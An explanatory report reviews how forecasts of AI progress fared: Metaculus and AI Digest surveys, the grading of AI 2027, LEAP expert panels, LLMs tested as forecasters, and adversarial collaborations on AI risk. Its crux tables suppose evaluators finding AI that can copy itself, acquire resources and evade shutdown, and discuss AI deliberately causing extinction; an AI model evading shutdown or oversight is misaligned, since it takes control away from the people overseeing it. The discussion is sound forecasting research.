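Forecasters have underestimated some kinds of AI progress and overestimated others. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved. Overall, the forecasts did not systematically overestimate or underestimate progress. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' market values, though this could have been chance.

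These results fit the view that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto is wary of that view because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

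Despite the prize money, the forecasts were only slightly better than chance. On Metaculus's log score, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible range gets zero. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site. Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than forecasts for less than a year. This doesn't show that accuracy holds up over decades, and it may only mean that the short-range forecasts were poor too.

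A survey about 2025 tested whether a group that expected fast progress would forecast better. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes them as fairly junior and worried about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

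| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
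| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group was almost exactly right about two benchmarks, somewhat low on OSWorld and far too low on Cybench. It was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. It forecast 88%, but all the models that Epoch AI had tried had together solved only 87% of the problems. Forecasting was easier for those who answered late, because OpenAI announced its o3 results while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

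The forecast for annualised revenue (a recent month or so of revenue projected over a full year) was low by nearly half. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew to 4.8 times its starting level.

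The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions that depend on one company's decisions are weak evidence of anyone's skill, though many respondents had specifically doubted that AI could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

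Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, which is the most relevant result for an institute choosing between views. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents who expected human-level machines sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But some people expect a long wait because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things, and their view is consistent with fast progress on benchmarks.

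The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were roughly right. It suggests that, naively, this puts the world on track for human-level AI in 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted 2025 just as well, so the same argument would support their dates too. Hardly anyone in the survey held a view like Narayanan and Kapoor's, so the survey couldn't test that view.

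Members of the AI Futures Project did well in the survey. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 results. These rankings cover only staff who agreed to publish their names. All three made their worst forecasts, relative to other people's, by overestimating progress on a benchmark.

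### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most views of the future because it includes many dated predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared the earliest predictions with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 50% means that something expected to take six months took a year. Overall, it estimates that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

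That figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they didn't want computing power to dominate a measure of what AI can do. This choice seems reasonable, and it made their own scenario look worse.

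The result of a comparison also depends on the baseline. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. At an 80% success rate, progress was at 66% of the pace of the curve the forecasters had published in 2025. That curve contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace their model should have predicted.

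OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Averaging revenue and valuation gave 80% of the predicted pace. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, later explained in the comments on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had reviewed the scenario, that the pace for valuation was 44%, which implies about 116% for revenue. He added that valuations had roughly caught up by the time he commented.

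The measure closest to the main claim of *AI 2027*, that AI will speed up AI research, had the lowest score. The authors estimated that this speed-up had progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts argued that the speed-up was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that it had grown about as fast as the authors expected, but that they now thought it had started from a lower level.

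A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the authors first thought that AI was speeding up research by 10%, and predicted that this would reach 30% in a year. At the end of the year they estimate the speed-up at 14%, but also decide that it had started at zero. It has then risen by 4 of the predicted 20 points if measured from the original starting point, which is 20% of the predicted pace, and by 14 points, or 70% of the pace, if measured from the corrected one. The 20% figure shows how far behind the scenario AI is, while the 70% figure is a better guide to how fast it's moving. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, however, so the authors are comparing one estimate with another.

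*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. AI may have caught up with the scenario somewhat, but Lifland and colleagues also dropped some predictions from the list. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. To tell whether progress sped up, a reader would need the pace for the same predictions on both dates.

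*AI 2027* was also less accurate about mid-2026 than about early 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepts that, contrary to the scenario, China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and that the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. The largest numerical error was about public attention, which hardly rose according to one survey.

An outsider who tracks 53 predictions from *AI 2027* had judged 14 of them confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track and 4 behind by spring 2026. Another 13 were starting to show signs of coming true, and 9 were too early to test. So 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were on track or better, which is 87% of the 31 with a clear status. The tracker's author found that predictions about security and government had come true sooner than those about capabilities. The author also thinks most capability predictions are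 running late, which is hard to reconcile with labelling only 4 predictions as behind.

These grades don't measure how much credit *AI 2027* deserves compared with another view. To calculate that, an institute would need the probabilities that both views gave to the same events. A scenario is one path out of many, and its authors may think each step likely but the whole path unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept almost any pace of progress on benchmarks without changing their minds. Fast revenue growth is harder for them to explain, although companies can spend heavily on AI before it changes their productivity.

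### When the forecasters' own model was surprised

The *AI 2027* authors moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. One milestone they forecast is an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029 until the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

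In August they were using three methods to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. One extended the trend in task lengths, another the trend in how much AI speeds up coding, and the third the growth of revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods and fed them into the same larger model. They say they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. Agreement between such methods is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who worked separately.

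Three months later, a new estimate from METR suggested that the model had been wrong. METR put Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive forecast from their model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

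If METR is right, the odds should shift by a factor of at least 5 from the authors' model toward a rival that had given this result a 20% chance. However, METR's estimate has a wide range, and a result at the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising. The authors responded by forecasting that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of this at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same trend.

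Other evidence from late 2026 points the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that it handles much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, he finds that the length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. METR and Naam could both be right. METR estimated the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, while Naam looked at the length of individual tasks at other companies, and AI could speed up research a lot by doing many short tasks. An institute that tracked only one of these measures would get a very different impression of whether *AI 2027* was on course than one that tracked only the other.

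### Forecasts that came due in 2026

Forecasters have continued to underestimate benchmark scores. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked in late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

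A commenter on that post objected that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the model's underlying ability could easily have been much lower or higher. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because the question asks about the score, but the score gives only a rough idea of how far they misjudged the model's ability.

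*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds the same pattern in several other forecasts, including some of Todd's own. Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and METR's measurements passed that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they had $100 billion by July.

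Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says that what the leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd made this comparison by judgment, without scoring the forecasts. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had publicly argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He reports that he and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

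Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would do so by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd thinks the solution is probably right, though he notes that full validation could take years. At Thanksgiving, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check.

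Todd gives two explanations for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come just before much larger ones, which a forecaster thinking only in percentage points would underestimate.

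A model with many parts can also fail because of one of them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the cost of computing, how much companies would spend and how quickly algorithms would improve to forecast when AI would become transformative. Her forecasts for spending and computing costs were close. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas a later estimate was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. An institute can find the inputs that matter most in advance by varying each one within its plausible range and seeing how much the forecast changes.

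The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, without probabilities, and grades its own predictions a year later. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. An analysis of the predictions through 2024 found that they were most accurate about what AI companies would do and least accurate about investment and geopolitics. Predicted events often happened, but later than the report expected. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China, which didn't happen within a year but had by 2022.

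The authors say they prefer surprising predictions, for which a 48% hit rate might be excellent. But as with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, the hit rate can't show whether the authors were overconfident.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can also make forecasts, and an institute could use them as cheap outside opinions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 language models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended, and on average 38 days after the forecast. Lu gave each model summaries of up to 30 relevant news articles, asked it for five separate forecasts and combined them.

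The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had scored about 0.20 in earlier research. Lu compares o3 with crowds of human forecasters who scored 0.149 in one study and 0.121 in another, but the crowds answered different questions from o3, so it's unclear who was better. Metaculus had paid people with good records to forecast some of the same questions as the models, and this group did significantly better than the models. Lu drew a straight line through the models' scores and estimated from it that models would catch up with such people before May 2027.

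ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a much larger scale. In early 2026 the superforecasters still led, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. On questions from prediction markets, the best AI system's error score was almost 50% higher than theirs. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on this test by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

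Good Judgment's objections to the test are reasonable, although it sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in AI falling short. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where access to figures matters more than judgment.

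The test also gives AI systems many chances to beat the superforecasters by luck. Suppose no system is as good as the superforecasters, but each has a 2.3% chance of getting a better score. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has done so is 69%. A single win would therefore be weak evidence of skill unless the same system kept its lead on new questions.

A system can be useful without forecasting better than the staff, as long as it makes different mistakes. When a group averages two forecasts, the earlier identity for crowds gives the combined Brier score as the average of the two scores minus a quarter of the average squared difference between the forecasts. If the staff score 0.15, the system scores 0.16 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average scores 0.145. Averaging beats the staff alone whenever the system's score is worse than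 theirs by less than half the average squared difference, a threshold of 0.02 in this example. An institute can calculate the squared difference before any questions resolve, but it can't calculate the scores until they do.

Forecasts from different models may not be independent. Developers train the models on much of the same public text, and in Lu's experiment all 12 saw the same news summaries, so they could easily share errors. Asking one model five times removes some random variation but adds no information. The wording of the request can also matter more than the choice of model. When Lu asked o3 to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the question, its Brier score worsened to 0.199, from about 0.135 when asked directly.

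An institute could measure how independent AI models are of its staff by recording both groups' forecasts on the same questions and checking how often they err in the same direction. It should get the models' forecasts before showing them any of its own forecasts or reasoning, just as colleagues should write down their forecasts before a discussion. But this would only test independence on questions that resolve soon. If a model agrees with the staff about 2045, they may just be hearing the same arguments again, because its training text probably includes many of the essays that shaped their views.

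## Expert surveys and structured debates about AI

Most of the questions that divide rival views of AI will stay open for years. In the meantime, an institute can use expert surveys and structured debates to learn what informed people believe and why they disagree, though neither method can settle who is right. Surveys show how widely opinions vary and whether they are changing. In a structured debate, opponents look together for the source of their disagreement.

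### What a panel of experts can show

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which included 339 experts at the time. The institute chose people policymakers would probably consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

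On many questions, each expert gives a range as well as a central forecast, so the institute can separate experts' individual uncertainty from the disagreement between them. Suppose half the experts expect AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030, the other half expect 30%, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within experts is then 100, the variance between them is also 100, and the total is 200. Murphy and colleagues found a similar split in the real panel, attributing 49% of the variation in forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If everyone in the example came to agree on 20% but stayed as unsure as before, the overall standard deviation would fall by less than a third, from about 14 points to 10.

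A median can hide a lot of disagreement. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. If the proofs announced in autumn 2026 hold up, the optimistic quarter were much closer to the truth, but nobody could have known from the survey which group that would be.

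The experts' professions explained little of their disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average. An institute that hires an economist to join a team of computer scientists may therefore get less variety of opinion than it expects. It could instead ask candidates for a few forecasts and look for answers that differ from its staff's.

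LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who answered. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. Participants had seen the same nine months of news, but 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

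The 2026 survey also asked about the arrival of AGI, defined as the point when most panelists agree that a commercially available system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

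The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI this century by one-half gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

### How wording changes the answer

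People can give very different answers to questions that seem equivalent. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed machine-learning researchers, asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2047 for every task, but 2116 for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 should apparently expect them to do every occupation by then too. AI Impacts has also found that people's answers imply later dates when they are asked how likely something is by a given year than when they are asked for the year by which it will reach a given probability.

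An institute that compares its staff's forecasts with a survey's should therefore ask its staff exactly the same questions. If the wording stays the same between rounds, changes in a survey's results are also easier to trust than the forecast dates themselves, because any bias from the wording probably affects every round similarly.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how people are asked to state them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. So the difference between someone who says 0.1% and someone who says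 0.001% may partly reflect how they were asked.

Bouchard mainly objects to a LEAP question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and make a short song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's. Panelists couldn't choose anything slower. Bouchard argues that this may have anchored them, making fast progress seem normal.

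Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reasonably defends the answer options but doesn't rule out anchoring. The institute could check for anchoring by giving a random half of the panel a version of the slow scenario with less progress, and Murphy says it is testing the effects of framing within LEAP.

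A second criticism led to a correction. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose one panelist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, while another thinks there's a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 30%, but only the second thinks a world that everyone calls slow is possible. After Bouchard and a blogger called titotal pointed this out, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

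The institute asked the question this way because nobody can directly measure whether AI progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward people who predicted them well. The drawback is that the panel could be wrong, and people would still be rewarded for predicting its votes.

### Four months of persuasion

Unlike a survey, which only collects opinions, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, gave its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts reasons to change theirs. A post by Hadshar and the institute describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered incentives for sharing good arguments as well as for accurate forecasts.

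The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

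Readers and participants suggested reasons the debate might not have been a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said team members wrote less as the tournament went on.

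### Opponents who looked for cruxes together

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would bear on their dispute. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

The organisers recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the results don't show how common either opinion is.

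The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays about AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with an opponent. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

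The gap hardly narrowed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Some of this change was unrelated to the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded. Only one mentioned understanding an argument better, the one about how often other species had survived the arrival of humans.

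Simple misunderstanding does not easily explain the lack of movement in the groups' views. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups knew that the sceptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little of the argument for danger came from observation. They also knew that the concerned group stressed the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

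However, the organisers judged the match themselves. They could have tested it more strictly by mixing up the summaries and asking each side to pick out the ones its opponents had written. Some participants also said that the other group still misunderstood them.

### Scoring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of the best into precise questions on which people spent about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate the remaining probability. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event,

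P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] / [1 − P(C)].

Rosenberg and colleagues rate a crux by its value of information, which is how much learning its answer should improve a person's forecast of the catastrophe on average. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her probability of catastrophe will rise to 28%. These numbers imply that if it doesn't, her probability will fall to about 15.7%. The table uses the logarithmic score to compare her forecasts if she ignores the answer with her forecasts if she updates on it.

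| | AI shows the behaviour | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability of this answer | 35% | 65% |
| Her new probability of catastrophe | 28% | 15.7% |
| Expected penalty if she stays at 20% | 0.611 | 0.441 |
| Expected penalty if she updates | 0.593 | 0.435 |
| Gain from updating | 0.018 | 0.006 |

Weighting the two gains by 35% and 65% gives about 0.010. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would eliminate Alice's whole expected penalty of 0.500, so this crux is worth about 2% as much as knowing the final answer. That was typical of the concerned group's best cruxes.

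An event that would matter enormously can still be a poor crux if people think it's very unlikely. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn very little from the question. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. An institute should list them separately, since a ranking by average value puts them near the bottom.

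Someone with a very low estimate also can't expect to change her mind much. Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher. This limits any search for cruxes with her, however good the questions are.

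### How much the cruxes explained

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. Before the participants considered any of these events, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was about 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
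|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

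The finding by evaluators was the best crux for bringing the groups together, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues give the numbers for one typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

1. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.
2. If evaluators reported the dangerous abilities, Blake would barely move but Yael would go up to 30.5%, so the gap would widen to about 30 points.
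3. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.
4. Blake thought the finding had a 15% chance and Yael thought it had 31.5%. Logarithmic pooling of these gives 22%.
5. With a 22% chance of the wider gap and a 78% chance of the narrower one, the average gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before.

Resolving the crux would close about 5% of the gap between the two groups, measured on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use. Most of the convergence would come from the concerned group becoming less worried as years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing.

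The expected convergence depends on using the pooled 22%, which gives some weight to Blake's belief that the abilities probably won't appear. With Yael's own 31.5%, the average gap would stay at 22.7 points, because she can't expect on balance to move towards Blake. With Blake's 15%, it would fall to about 20.9. Each participant can honestly agree that the question is a good crux while expecting the other to move more.

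Some events would push the groups further apart. One participant, Riley, put the risk at 30% and expected to halve that estimate if the named safety researchers halved theirs. If they didn't, Riley's estimate would rise to nearly 34%. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at almost zero, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, the gap between Riley and Claire would most likely widen.

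For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were safety researchers. The median sceptic would have ignored a change of mind among the safety researchers. Participants had good reasons to trust people whose judgment they knew, but each group had heard the other side and still discounted its authorities. Inviting outside speakers, the usual remedy for an epistemic bubble, therefore wouldn't have been enough.

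Economic growth was a weak crux, even though people often debate it. Average US growth of 4% a year until 2030 would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. Much faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about whether it raised or lowered the risk. Ten said that a year before 2070 with world economic growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had managed to control very capable AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. An institute might therefore spend months improving a forecast of economic growth without getting any closer to agreement about the risk.

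All the scores come from small groups, and most of the rankings could easily have been different with other participants. The organisers also asked about each event separately, so the scores don't show how participants would respond to several surprises at once. If ten cruxes each closed 5% of whatever gap remained, together they would close about 40%, but many of the events would probably happen together or not at all.

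### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Their views on harm from AI were much closer for the distant future than for this century. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

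| Median chance that severe harm from AI begins | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

A large part of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that robots would improve more slowly than software, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. But timing doesn't explain the whole dispute, because both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The concerned group put the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%.

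Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to beliefs that aren't specifically about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that humans, a more intelligent species, had often wiped out others when they arrived, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. Forecasting questions about AI in 2030 can't settle how far to trust such theoretical arguments. An institute could at least check how well similar arguments have predicted other technologies, though people would probably disagree about which cases were similar.

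### When opponents write an article together

A joint essay in Asterisk on where *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree took far fewer resources. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Besides their shared expectations for the next few years, both sides agreed that *AI as Normal Technology* will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that paper, accept this condition.

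Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number. If the first group gave strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and the second gave it 5%, its arrival by then would favour the first group by 12 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by about 2.4 to 1. The question would be a good crux, but an institute might have to wait until 2035 for the answer.

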